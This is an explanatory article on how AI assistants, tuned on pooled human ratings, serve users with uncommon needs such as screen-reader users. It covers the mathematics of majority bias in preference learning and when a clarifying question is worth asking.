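# How AI Assistants Can Discover the Needs of Atypical Users

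## What does it mean to be far from the median user?

Developers tune AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the pooled preferences of many people, so an assistant's default behavior tends to suit common needs better than rare ones. Researchers in machine learning, human–computer interaction and disability studies have looked for ways an assistant could find out what a particular person needs without relying on stereotypes or questioning every user. Disability is the best-documented case, but the same reasoning applies to anyone with an unusual requirement, such as a translator who needs every line break preserved.

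Suppose two people ask an assistant to compare four phone plans by price, data allowance and length of contract. One reads on a screen, and a table is the best answer. The other uses a screen reader, which reads the screen's contents aloud or sends them to a braille display, and may find it easier to use a list that gives each plan's name followed by its three facts. The assistant can't tell from the request alone which format each person needs.

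When a table's headers aren't coded, a screen reader reads out the values without the headers that explain them. In an example Cal State LA gives web designers, someone listening to a class timetable hears "205, 1, 15, 9, 6" and has to work out that the 6 is the room. *A Protocol for Evaluating the Accessibility of AI-Generated Educational Materials* (2026) reports the same problem in documents that AI tools produced from a generic instruction. The tables had visible borders but no coded headers.

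Which layout works better for a screen-reader user depends on the coding, the task and the person. In *Find and Seek* (Williams, Clarke and colleagues, 2019), 21 screen-reader users looked things up on web pages, some with a purely visual grid and some with the grid coded as a real table. Finding a single item took about as long either way. Finding one that met two criteria, which is closer to choosing a phone plan, took 147 seconds on average with coded tables and 266 without. Fifteen of the 21 got it right with coded tables, compared with 8 without. The researchers had first coached everyone in table commands, and they compared coded tables only with visual grids, so the study doesn't show whether a coded table is better than a well-made list. It does show that tables shouldn't be ruled out just because someone uses a screen reader. However, six participants said that they rarely use tables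 or avoid large sets of data altogether.

### Where defaults come from

An AI assistant is built on a language model, a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual stages of the further training that turns this model into an assistant. Developers first train the model on example requests with good answers. Human raters then compare alternative answers to the same request, and the developers use those comparisons to build a reward model, a second program that scores answers. Finally, they adjust the assistant so that its answers score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

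The result is a set of defaults for things like answer length, formality, and the use of tables, which the assistant follows unless the user specifies otherwise. Developers also write some defaults down. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about an earlier version of the company's published rules for its models, described a default style that was "warm, empathetic, and helpful", along with guidance on formatting and on how the style could change.

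The median user means someone whose needs match what most raters preferred. Such a person may not exist. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that training on averaged ratings serves a hypothetical user who matches no real person particularly well. An atypical user is anyone whom the default fits poorly in at least one respect that matters to them.

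Personalisation means changing the assistant's behaviour for one person. It can involve retraining a small part of the model for each user, or adding facts about the user to the text the model reads before it answers. Many people can add these facts themselves on a settings page. AbilityNet's *Everyone's talking to ChatGPT* suggests entries such as "I am blind, so please describe any visual content in full detail."

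### Three ways of being atypical

Some people are typical in most respects but have one rare need that matters a great deal. For *Finding the Signal in the Noise*, Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 blind people who use AI tools to solve computer problems. One of them described the stock advice to reset a program to its defaults. This is harmless for most users, but it could erase the accessibility settings he relies on, and he called restoring his setup "a whole project".

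Other people have no single striking need and still fit badly, because they depart a little from the default on many points at once. Gârbacea's example is a user in the minority on formality, on level of detail and on communication style, who gets a poor match on all of them together. Some invented numbers give a feel for the effect. Say an answer has ten such features, and on each of them the default suits 80% of people. If the features were independent, the share of people suited on all ten would be

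$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11,$$

or about one in nine. The average person would have two misfits, and roughly six people in a thousand would have six or more, without holding any one preference that is especially rare. Real departures tend to travel together (a person new to English may want short sentences and also fewer idioms), which would put more people at both extremes.

Needs also change from day to day. *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, Basson and colleagues, 2019) points out that disability varies in intensity and often shifts over time. Gârbacea adds that urgency, stress and growing expertise alter what the same person wants. Someone with migraines might read a dense table happily on Monday and manage only a few plain lines on Tuesday, so a saved setting would be right on only one of those days. Needs can also change when someone switches devices.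 A man in the study by Kodandaram and colleagues asked about JAWS, a screen reader for Windows, and got an answer that mixed in steps for the screen reader on his iPhone, which he attributed to an older chat. He went through the menus repeatedly before he realised what had happened.

### Needs, preferences and how an assistant learns of them

A need is something a response can't ignore without becoming unusable or harmful, whereas ignoring a preference only makes the response less good. An access need, such as captions, a step-free route or plain language, is a need that must be met for a person to take part or use something at all.

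The same feature of an answer, such as its length, can be a preference for one user and a need for another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats length as a matter of taste, where one user likes a detailed answer and another finds it too verbose. A sighted reader who dislikes long answers can skim them, but one blind participant in the interviews described having to listen, rewind and listen again to find the steps "hidden in the middle". She did eventually find them, so perhaps the long answer caused her severe difficulty without a shorter one being strictly a need. Many real cases are similarly borderline. Rating data will not help classify them, because a comparison records only which of two answers the rater preferred, not whether the other was slightly duller or useless.

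An assistant can learn about either by elicitation or by inference. Elicitation means asking, offering choices or inviting correction. The assistant might ask a clarifying question before it answers ("Do you want this as a table or a list?"), or it might answer at once and say that it has used a table but can switch. Inference means guessing from cues, history or group membership without asking. For example, Trewin and colleagues say that a preference for large fonts could serve as a proxy for poor sight. They call attempts to infer disability "an ethical minefield" and suggest that a system that detects disability may need to make its inferences visible, optional and open to challenge.

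When users disclose something about themselves, an assistant still has to guess what they need. If a user writes "I am blind", the assistant has to work out which layout would suit them. The Digital Accessibility Centre describes a blind man who asks ChatGPT for instructions "from a blindness perspective" and got a method for making an omelette by touch, sound and smell. But participants in the 2026 interviews had told the assistant that they were blind and still received directions such as "click the green button".

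### Treviranus's argument about averages

Jutta Treviranus thinks that collecting more data about disabled people, the usual proposal when a system serves a minority badly, doesn't address their main problem. She directs an inclusive-design institute at OCAD University in Toronto and chaired the committee behind Canada's accessible-AI standard.

Since 1979, Jutta Treviranus has asked almost everyone she meets what they need to thrive and take part in society. *The tyranny of the average*, published in University Affairs, describes a plot of their answers as a "human starburst": 80% of the points fall in the central 20% of the space, and the rest are spread across the remaining 80%, growing further apart towards the edge. Disabled people's needs are mostly in that outer region. A system that picks whatever is statistically likely will serve people near the centre well and people at the edge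 badly.

Treviranus (2024) explains in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) vs. Difference* that proportional representation does not change this, because disabled people differ "from the average and from each other". If 150 of 1,000 raters are disabled, a proportional share, and they are split evenly among fifty different requirements, each requirement gets three votes. Adding another 150 disabled raters raises that to only six, against 850 for the default.

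Jutta Treviranus's best-known case concerns a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards. In This is HCD's podcast interview *Dr. Jutta Treviranus* (2026), she recalls testing several models for self-driving vehicles in 2013 with a recording of this friend at a crossing. Every model would have driven on. The developers added more data about wheelchair users at intersections, but when retested, the models would still have driven on, with greater confidence, because the new data included even more wheelchairs moving forwards.

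She describes the survey as informal and ad hoc, so the 80 and the 20 are better taken as a sketch than as a measurement. The wheelchair story involves one person and models that are now 13 years old, but it shows how more data about a group can strengthen a generalisation that is false of one of its members. Philippa Duell-Piening, a scholar of disability and human rights, reaches a similar conclusion from a legal perspective in Verfassungsblog's *The Limits of Representation* (2026). She argues that subgroups are small and varied, and that many disabled people have good reasons to withhold information, so representative data may be out of reach for some of them. She points to an alternative from another researcher, Wald, which is to personalise instead of classify.

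Treviranus overstates her argument, though, when she treats every kind of AI as bound to favor the average. A language model predicts what is likely given the text it receives, which can include what the user has just said. The omelette recipe, for example, was far from the average recipe. Her case is strongest against defaults, and against any assistant at a cold start, when it has no useful history of the user. Her institute, the Inclusive Design Research Centre, advises against relying on AI at all for people who fall outside the training data. This seems sensible for a system that decides on benefits. For an assistant that somebody has chosen to use, it would avoid the risk but also rule out help like the omelette recipe.

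A second objection is that many disabled people do share needs. Treviranus says in the interview that disability has "no cluster", which is partly true. In 2019, Trewin and colleagues, including Treviranus, made the milder claim that disabled people may be outliers or may fit one of many very different subgroups. The AI Now Institute (2019) also stresses that people with the "same" disability can lead very different lives. Even among blind programmers, according to *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025), some like to switch their screen reader between its two navigation modes, while others find the switching uncomfortable. Yet all 14 people whom Kodandaram and colleagues interviewed wanted headings in online forums so that they could jump from post to post. People whose needs differ greatly overall can still share a particular need, and an assistant usually has to meet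 only a few needs at a time.

Meeting a rare need by default can also help everybody else, or at least not inconvenience them. For example, coded table headers don't change how a table looks to a sighted reader, and the University of Illinois tells its staff that accessible tables benefit sighted users too. An assistant should produce them without asking. This only works where needs do not conflict. AbilityNet's sample settings include a request for visual content in full detail and another for simple, clear language, and it would be hard to satisfy both with a single default.

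### Stereotyping, over-asking and silence

When users' needs conflict, an assistant that knows little about its user can go wrong by stereotyping, or treating a guess about a group as knowledge of a person. Giving every screen-reader user a list is stereotyping, even if well meant, and could slow some of them down, based on the evidence from Williams and colleagues.

An assistant can also ask too many questions. If one user in fifty needs a different layout, asking everyone about it interrupts 49 people for each person it helps. Atypical users also have to repeat themselves if the assistant doesn't save their answers. Half of the blind participants in the 2026 interviews complained of having to restate their screen reader, operating system and browser in every new chat, and one said he was tired before he had asked his real question.

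The remaining error is giving the default answer without asking anything or stating what was assumed. One participant who forgot to mention Windows got instructions for a Mac, with no hint that there was a choice. Developers have little to notice in such cases, because the assistant hasn't interrupted or typecast anyone. Treviranus argues that official risk assessments similarly overlook harms to very small minorities, dismissing them as anecdotal and requiring action only above a threshold of impact. One person can meet a great many of these small failures in a day, each below that threshold.

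## Why does tuning favour the majority's preferences?

When a request doesn't indicate which format the user needs, an assistant tuned on pooled ratings will usually produce the one most raters liked. If 90% of raters prefer a format, the assistant can end up using it in nearly 100% of its answers to such requests. Most of that increase comes from a single setting in the tuning procedure.

### From votes to answers

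Take the phone plans again. Developers show raters two answers, a table (format A) and a list (format B), and nine raters in ten pick the table. The developers then fit a reward model, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}},$$

where the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers A to B. The odds of preferring A are then $e^{r(A)-r(B)}$, so odds of 9 to 1 mean a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, between the two scores.

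In the tuning that follows, a model that chases the score alone can drift into strange text, so the developers also penalise it for straying from a reference model, usually the same model as it stood before this stage. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, set out the goal, which is to make this quantity as large as possible:

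$$\sum_{y} \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_{y} \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}.$$

Here π, called the policy, is the set of probabilities with which the tuned model gives each possible answer *y*, and π_ref is the same thing for the reference model. The first sum is the tuned model's average score. The second, known as the KL divergence, measures how far the tuned model has moved from the reference model, and β is the weight on staying near the reference. The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales them to add up to one. For the two formats this gives

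$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{ref}(A)}{\pi_{ref}(B)} \times 9^{1/\beta}.$$

If the reference model is equally likely to produce either format, the tuned odds are 9^(1/β). At β = 1 they are 9 to 1, the same as among the raters. At β = 0.5 they are 81 to 1, and at β = 0.1 about 3.5 billion to 1. Slocum and colleagues say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1.

Starting from a reference model that favours lists doesn't help much. If it favoured them by 9 to 1, the tuned odds at β = 0.1 would still be about 387 million to 1 in favour of tables. The reference model can also suppress an answer by itself. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, a 2024 paper that calls the extreme case of favouring the majority "preference collapse", points out that an answer with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability after tuning, whatever the raters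 prefer.

These odds describe a mathematical optimum for one request with two possible answers. Real training stops short of that optimum and has to generalise across many requests, so the 3.5 billion isn't a forecast. But the narrowing does happen in practice. When Slocum and colleagues asked a model tuned in this general way for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, it kept giving the doctor the same name.

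Sharpening a majority makes sense if the minority votes are mistakes. Raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in one widely used dataset, and Slocum and colleagues note that researchers attribute much of this to random error. If one rater in ten clicked the wrong button, the assistant should ignore that vote. But a wrong click looks the same in the data as a blind rater's considered choice of a list.

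### How much it mattered

A comparison also doesn't record how much better the preferred answer is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the example of correcting an obvious spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly every rater would prefer the corrected answer in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry formula assigns both corrections about the same value. The paper proves that no method using only such comparisons can always find the best model.

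Votes also don't record how strongly different people prefer an answer. Suppose nine raters each value the table one point more than the list, while the tenth finds the table unusable and values the list 20 points more. Averaged over all ten, the list is better by 1.1 points. If the tenth rater only mildly preferred the list, by one point, the table would be better by 0.8. The vote is nine to one either way, so the learned reward favours the table by 2.2 in both cases, and the tenth rater's need gets the same weight as a mild preference.

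Whitfill and Slocum suggest asking raters what they would pay for the better answer. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments, and their raters reported that each took only 6–10% longer than a plain vote. The prices look sensible, at 6.34 for replacing an error message with a real answer about data structures and 0.13 for choosing between two adequate explanations of "nuclear family".

Prices would only partly help an atypical user. The method is meant to capture a developer's priorities across requests, not to weigh one person against another. It also divides each rater's prices by the spread of those prices, so a rater who finds most failures serious ends up on the same scale as one who finds most of them trivial. And a sighted rater may see no reason to pay for coded table headers.

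### Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows what a reward model learns when raters differ in ways that it has no record of. The paper calls these differences "hidden context". In its example, a company tunes a college-admissions assistant on its customers' ratings. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. The majority gains a little, and poorer students lose information they may need to afford college. When there are more than two possible answers, however, the one the reward model scores highest isn't always the majority's favourite.

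Their main theorem says that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a random rater prefers it to another candidate:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of candidates and p(a, b) is the share of raters who prefer a to b. With two formats this is just a majority vote. With three or more it rewards answers that do fairly well against everything.

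Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show what can go wrong with an example about the length of summaries. Three equally common types of user value the lengths as follows:

| Summary | Wants long | Wants short | Slightly prefers medium | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

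Medium has the lowest average and the highest Borda count. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone with a three-point preference votes for the option they prefer 95% of the time and someone with a one-point preference 73% of the time, so strong feelings add few votes. Medium wins very narrowly, however, with about 50.3% of its comparisons against either rival, and at β = 0.1 a tuned model would write it only 14% more often than each of the others. A model tuned on the true averages would write each of the others 28 times as often as medium. The example proves that the ranking can be reversed, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

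Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the general tendency as favouring answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some people strongly support, which can give bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones. They add that many prominent systems first reduce the votes on each pair of answers to a single majority label. This produces a different rule, Copeland's, which scores an answer by how many head-to-head contests it wins, and it discards the minority's votes before the reward model is trained.

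More ratings of the same kind wouldn't fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit of each answer from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also prove that pooling the comparisons gives the right ranking when disagreement is random noise of the same kind for every answer. Access needs don't meet that condition, because a blind user's objection to an uncoded table is systematic and specific to tables.

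### Attempts to protect minorities

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured how well a single reward model predicts a minority's preferences. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences, and trained the model on various mixtures of the two. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted the choices of the group that later became the minority 70% of the time. When the majority was twice as large, this fell to 49%, which was most of the total drop. At ten to one it was 42%, worse than chance. Accuracy for the majority rose from 67% to 72%.

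One remedy is to group raters by how they vote, fit a reward model to each group, and tune one assistant to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off. In one test, this assistant's answers beat the untuned model's 56% of the time by the minority's standards, compared with 45% for an assistant tuned with a single reward model on data where the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one. By the majority's standards, the figures were 58% and 56%. GPT-4 both stood in for the raters and judged the answers, so the test is better evidence about the algorithm than about people.

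Shirali and colleagues object in principle to helping the worst-off group first. Comparisons reveal only the differences between a person's scores. Adding ten points to every score in one group would change none of its votes, but it may change which group counts as the worst off. They prove that a weighted average is the only way to combine groups that avoids this kind of ambiguity. This rules out helping the worst-off group first unless developers have some other way to put the groups on a common scale.

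*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the usual reward model as fitted to a "mythical user" and works out how much average satisfaction real users can lose as a result. In the worst case, the loss grows exponentially with how decisively individuals choose between answers. Nash learning looks for a policy that no other would beat in a head-to-head vote, instead of giving each answer a single score. Its worst-case loss grows only linearly, which is the best any method can guarantee when each person supplies one comparison.

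Another approach keeps the reward model but changes its output to show disagreement between raters. The version Siththaranjan and colleagues built gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. Differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. So the model could detect that raters were applying different standards. Developers could learn from a wide range of scores for answers with tables that some people dislike tables, but not who those people are.

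Slocum and colleagues target the exponent by splitting the penalty in two, which lets developers keep the model close to the reference without also reducing variety. At one setting, the tuned model reproduces the raters' own proportions, 9 to 1 in the phone-plan case, but they found that quality was best at a setting between that one and ordinary tuning.

### Nobody can vote for an answer they weren't shown

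All of these methods depend on raters seeing an answer that suits them. If a blind rater gets four candidate answers and all four are tables, she can't show by voting that she needed a list. The mix of candidates also has subtler effects. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising one answer's share of the candidates from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compared what people want with what models offer. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests such as travel recommendations, each participant chose among four answers. The researchers had picked three of them to differ in values, for example between a religious and a secular outlook, or between economic security and self-expression.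 People's choices varied widely in every country. When 21 leading models answered the same requests freely, nearly all their English answers were secular and self-expressive, within a range that covered only 41% of participants' scores.

Developers usually get candidate answers by sampling a model several times, but this rarely produced the missing views. On average, a set of four included an answer with traditional values 15% of the time and one that stressed security 30% of the time. Asking one model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. When the researchers tried to tune models towards each set of values, models trained on the usual candidates beat the original model only slightly more often than chance, while those trained on the varied candidates won roughly 70–90% of the time.

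The team used varied candidates to build Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The typical rater completed 26 conversations, and at least ten people rated each of 2,582 shared requests. The dataset links each vote to a rater, so a developer can check whether someone who rejects tables does so every time, which helps distinguish a stable need from a mistake. Raters also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons, where they could at least give a reason such as "my screen reader skips the headers".

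The survey was about values, and the researchers didn't test whether candidates vary as little in layout or reading level. They probably do, since they come from models that already have defaults. Developers could ask for four different layouts as easily as for four outlooks, but someone has to think of the layouts first, which is hardest for the rarest needs.

Some developers save money by having AI models simulate the raters. These simulations are more accurate for some individuals than for others, so tuning can miss the preferences of people they represent badly. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that allocates a limited number of human ratings where they would most improve the data on these people, instead of spreading them evenly.

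### Personal or shared?

Gârbacea would abandon the pooled target altogether. In her 2026 paper, she argues that it fits nobody well and cites a benchmark on which personalised models beat general ones by 15–30%. She answers the objection that most users already seem satisfied by saying that they have never seen the alternative, and that an average hides the people who are served badly.

Part of the case for shared defaults is that storing and running something different for every user takes resources. Shirali and colleagues expect individual reward models to require significant training and storage. But Gârbacea thinks engineers have largely solved the computing problem, and cites a system that serves thousands of small personal add-ons from one graphics processor.

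Safety and predictability are stronger reasons to give everyone the same assistant. A warning about mixing two medicines shouldn't depend on whether the user likes warnings. If every user has a slightly different assistant, auditors can't easily check how they all behave, and a teacher can't tell a class what they will see. A detailed profile of a user can also help a company manipulate them, or can reveal a health condition they never mentioned.

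Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which the assistant can adjust tone, length, format and level of expertise, uses safeguards on sensitive topics, and keeps factual accuracy and safety information the same for everyone. This seems about right for most of the needs discussed here, because a list and a table can present the same facts. But which facts count as safety information depends on who is asking. A reset would erase the blind man's accessibility settings, so a good answer to him includes a warning that most users don't need.

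She also claims that personalisation helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off. This is true only if the assistant can tell which users have which preferences.

### What training can't supply

Suppose that two people send exactly the same request for a comparison of phone plans, with no history and nothing saved. The model receives identical text from both, so it draws both answers from the same probabilities. Training can change those probabilities, but it can't make them different for the two people. If 90% of users need a table and 10% need a list, the options are as follows:

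| What the assistant does | Table users suited | List users suited | Everyone suited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives a table | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Gives tables nine times in ten | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| Gives each format half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Knows which format the user needs | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary tuning comes close to the top row. Reproducing the raters' proportions gives the second row, which suits fewer people overall and still gives list users the wrong format nine times in ten. A rule that protects the worst-off group would choose an even split if each group gained equally from its own format. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) make the general point that matching the spread of opinion in a population doesn't guarantee a suitable answer for any particular user. An accurate overall match can even hide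 large errors for each subgroup. The assistant could give both formats every time, but that would make every answer longer, and long answers are themselves a problem for some screen-reader users.

Methods described as personalised or minority-aware still need information about the user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, a 2026 paper, computes each user's reward from that user's own past comparisons. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, adapt a model to a community with 500 or fewer labelled comparisons, but the labels have to come from that community. They also found that standard tuning can weaken or erase the internal signals that separate answers a less mainstream group likes from answers it dislikes. A tuned model may therefore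 be a poor substitute for the group's own raters.

In *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025) predict how satisfied people are with emotional-support conversations. They train one model for a majority and one for a minority, and assign each user to whichever model gives that user's dialogue a higher probability. Users don't have to declare a group, but they can't be assigned to one until they have said something. The groups only roughly match atypical needs. They counted a conversation as majority if more than 60% of its ratings were high, which put 18.6% of conversations in a minority made up of people who were often dissatisfied, for whatever reason.

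These methods have little to work with when a user is new (a "cold start"). *P-GenRM* (2026) combines a new user's sparse feedback with patterns shared by other users. On one test, its rankings of answers had an average correlation of 0.64 with the correct ones, compared with 0.62 for a general model about thirty times its size without the personalisation. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that a new user has no history to learn from, and its system asks a few questions before it answers. Other researchers reward assistants during training for asking useful clarifying questions.

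## When is a question worth the user's time?

Questions take up users' time. In the 1960s, decision theorists worked out how to tell whether an answer is worth that time. Their method compares the result an assistant can expect if it acts now with the result it can expect if it learns the answer first. The difference is the question's value of information, and the question is worth asking only if this value is greater than the value of the user's time it takes up.

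Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the idea to assistants built on language models. Let θ be what the user needs, b(θ) the probability the assistant gives to each possible need, and U(θ, a) a score for how well action *a* serves someone with need θ. An assistant that acts at once should choose the action with the best average score, which is

$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, U(\theta, a).$$

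If it asks question *q* instead, it will hear some answer *y*, revise its probabilities to $b_y$, and then choose the best action in the light of that answer. The value of the question is the average improvement:

$$VoI(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q, b)\, V(b_y) - V(b).$$

The assistant asks whichever possible question has the most value beyond the user's time it takes up. If no question is worth the user's time, the assistant acts without asking.

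All of this value comes from the chance that the assistant will do something different once it has heard the answer. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) includes a formal version of the point: an answer that changes neither the assistant's beliefs, nor what the user has authorised, nor the value of later actions can't have a positive value. In the other direction, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, restate a well-known proof that free information never makes the expected result worse, provided the assistant uses it properly. So the case against asking always rests on cost. (Information gain, a related measure, counts only how much an answer reduces uncertainty, whatever is at stake.)

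Whether a question is worth asking can depend as much on the stakes as on the uncertainty. Dong and colleagues had an assistant guess an animal for a reward of 1 and diagnose a disease for a reward of 10. In both tasks, each question deducted 0.05. In the medical task, the assistant kept asking questions for several rounds after a method that stops at a fixed level of confidence had given its diagnosis.

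### A walk with steps in it

Suppose people ask an assistant to plan a walk around an old city and don't mention stairs. The ordinary walk is worth 10 to a user who can climb stairs and −40 to one who can't and discovers them halfway up to the castle. A step-free walk that misses one good view is worth 9.5 to the first user and 10 to the second.

If 2% of users need a step-free route, the ordinary walk scores 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 40 = 9.0 on average, and the step-free walk scores 0.98 × 9.5 + 0.02 × 10 = 9.51. If the assistant doesn't ask, it should give everyone the step-free walk. If it asks and gets a truthful answer, it can give each user the right walk and score 10. Asking therefore raises the average score by 0.49, so it is worthwhile only if the time it takes the user lowers the score by less than that.

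If only 0.2% of users need a step-free route, the ordinary walk scores 9.90 and the step-free walk about 9.50. The ordinary walk is now the best policy without a question, and the most a question can be worth falls to 0.10. A user who can't climb stairs still loses 50 points by getting the wrong walk. The best default now gives all of these users a route with steps, whereas at 2% it gave them a step-free one.

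The better default switches from the ordinary walk to the step-free walk when about 1% of users can't climb stairs. The question is worth the most at that share, but still just under 0.5 points, because the assistant can offer everyone the step-free walk without asking, and it is nearly as good for people who can climb stairs. If the step-free walk were dull and scored only 5 with people who can climb stairs, the ordinary walk would be the better default at 2%, and the question would be worth a full point.

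If 0.2% of a million users have a need, a question that takes 0.25 points from each user would take 250,000 points in total and save 2,000 people 50 points each, or 100,000. Treviranus objects to this kind of reasoning when risk assessments dismiss harms to very small minorities. Either of two changes could make the question worthwhile. The assistant could save the user's reply, which would save an average of 0.10 points per user on each walk and outweigh the 0.25 points lost by the third walk, as long as the need hasn't changed. Or the developers could count a point lost by someone who can't use the assistant's answer at all as about two and a half times a point lost to a moment's irritation.

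### Answering first and saying what was assumed

An assistant can also answer immediately and state its assumption: "This route has about 90 steps. Tell me if you need a step-free one." Only users with that need have to reply. We can assume that reading the extra sentences is a burden of 0.05 for every user, and that replying and reading a second answer is a burden of 1.

| What the assistant does | 2% need step-free | 0.2% need step-free |
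|---|---|---|
| Ordinary walk, no comment | 9.00 | 9.90 |
| Step-free walk, no comment | 9.51 | 9.50 |
| Asks first, at a cost of 0.25 | 9.75 | 9.75 |
| Ordinary walk with stated assumption, everyone affected replies | 9.93 | 9.95 |
| Ordinary walk with stated assumption, half of those affected reply | 9.44 | 9.90 |

At 2%, stating the assumption is the best policy if everyone affected replies. If only half of them reply, it is worse than silently giving everyone the step-free walk. About 82% have to reply for it to beat asking the question, and about 57% for it to beat the step-free default.

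Which walk the assistant assumes also matters. Had it offered the step-free walk and invited people to ask for the other one, nobody would have had a reason to reply, since replying subtracts 1 point and the ordinary walk is only half a point better for those who can manage it. The invitation would subtract 0.05 points and change nothing. Stating an assumption helps when a mistake would be serious, the user can see it coming, and the assistant hasn't yet done anything irreversible.

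OpenAI's rules for its models have recommended both methods. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the early 2025 version, lists the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". A later version told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when asked to "clean up my desktop" (OpenAI, 2025). *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company has since reorganised the rules around five values.

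Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested how many fewer questions an assistant can ask when users are able to correct its answers. Their system, REVOIR, estimates whether it is better to ask a question or to answer and let the user correct it, then does whichever is better. They gave it ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions, and had a second model play the user. With a small model and generous limits on how much users were willing to read and write, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions per conversation when users could not correct its answer. When they could, it asked 2.6 and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were slightly better. A version designed only to reduce its uncertainty asked about nine questions without corrections and 8.5 with them.

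The simulated users were meant to object whenever an answer missed their meaning, which corresponds to the hopeful row of the table. Real people may object less often. Nine annotators read some of the conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They accepted ten of 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected, including several that looked fine but conflicted with what the user had meant. The sample is small and the annotators were playing a part, but the result suggests that some users won't notice that an answer rests on a wrong assumption unless the assistant states the assumption plainly.

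The assistant could also give both walks. One of the newer models in the same tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, often listed the actors from every version of the film, and its direct answers scored higher than the answers from systems that asked questions. But the scoring didn't penalise length. In the city, giving both walks would be better than asking only if the extra reading reduced the value to the user by less than 0.25.

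### When one answer says something about the others

The walk involves a single need. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) studies a task with many open choices, where the answer to one question helps predict the answers to the rest. A travel itinerary might have *n* features, such as the hotel, the restaurant and the way of getting to the airport, each either cheap or expensive. Users belong to one of two clusters, say thrifty and lavish travellers, with a share α in one cluster and 1 − α in the other. Every user starts with their cluster's preference on all *n* features. Each preference then flips with probability *p* < 1/2, which the researchers call noise. At *p* = 0.1, a thrifty traveller wants the expensive option for about one feature in ten.

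The assistant knows α and *p*, but not who is asking. It can't ask users which cluster they belong to, perhaps because the clusters have no obvious names or because people would rather not discuss their finances. It can ask about *k* individual features, and it has to guess the others. If *B* of its guesses are wrong, the user's utility is

$$U = n - k - B.$$

Asking a question therefore lowers the score by as much as a wrong guess does. Asking about the hotel gains at most one point, because the assistant then gets the hotel right, but loses one point for the question. So a question can raise the total score only if the answer also improves the assistant's other guesses.

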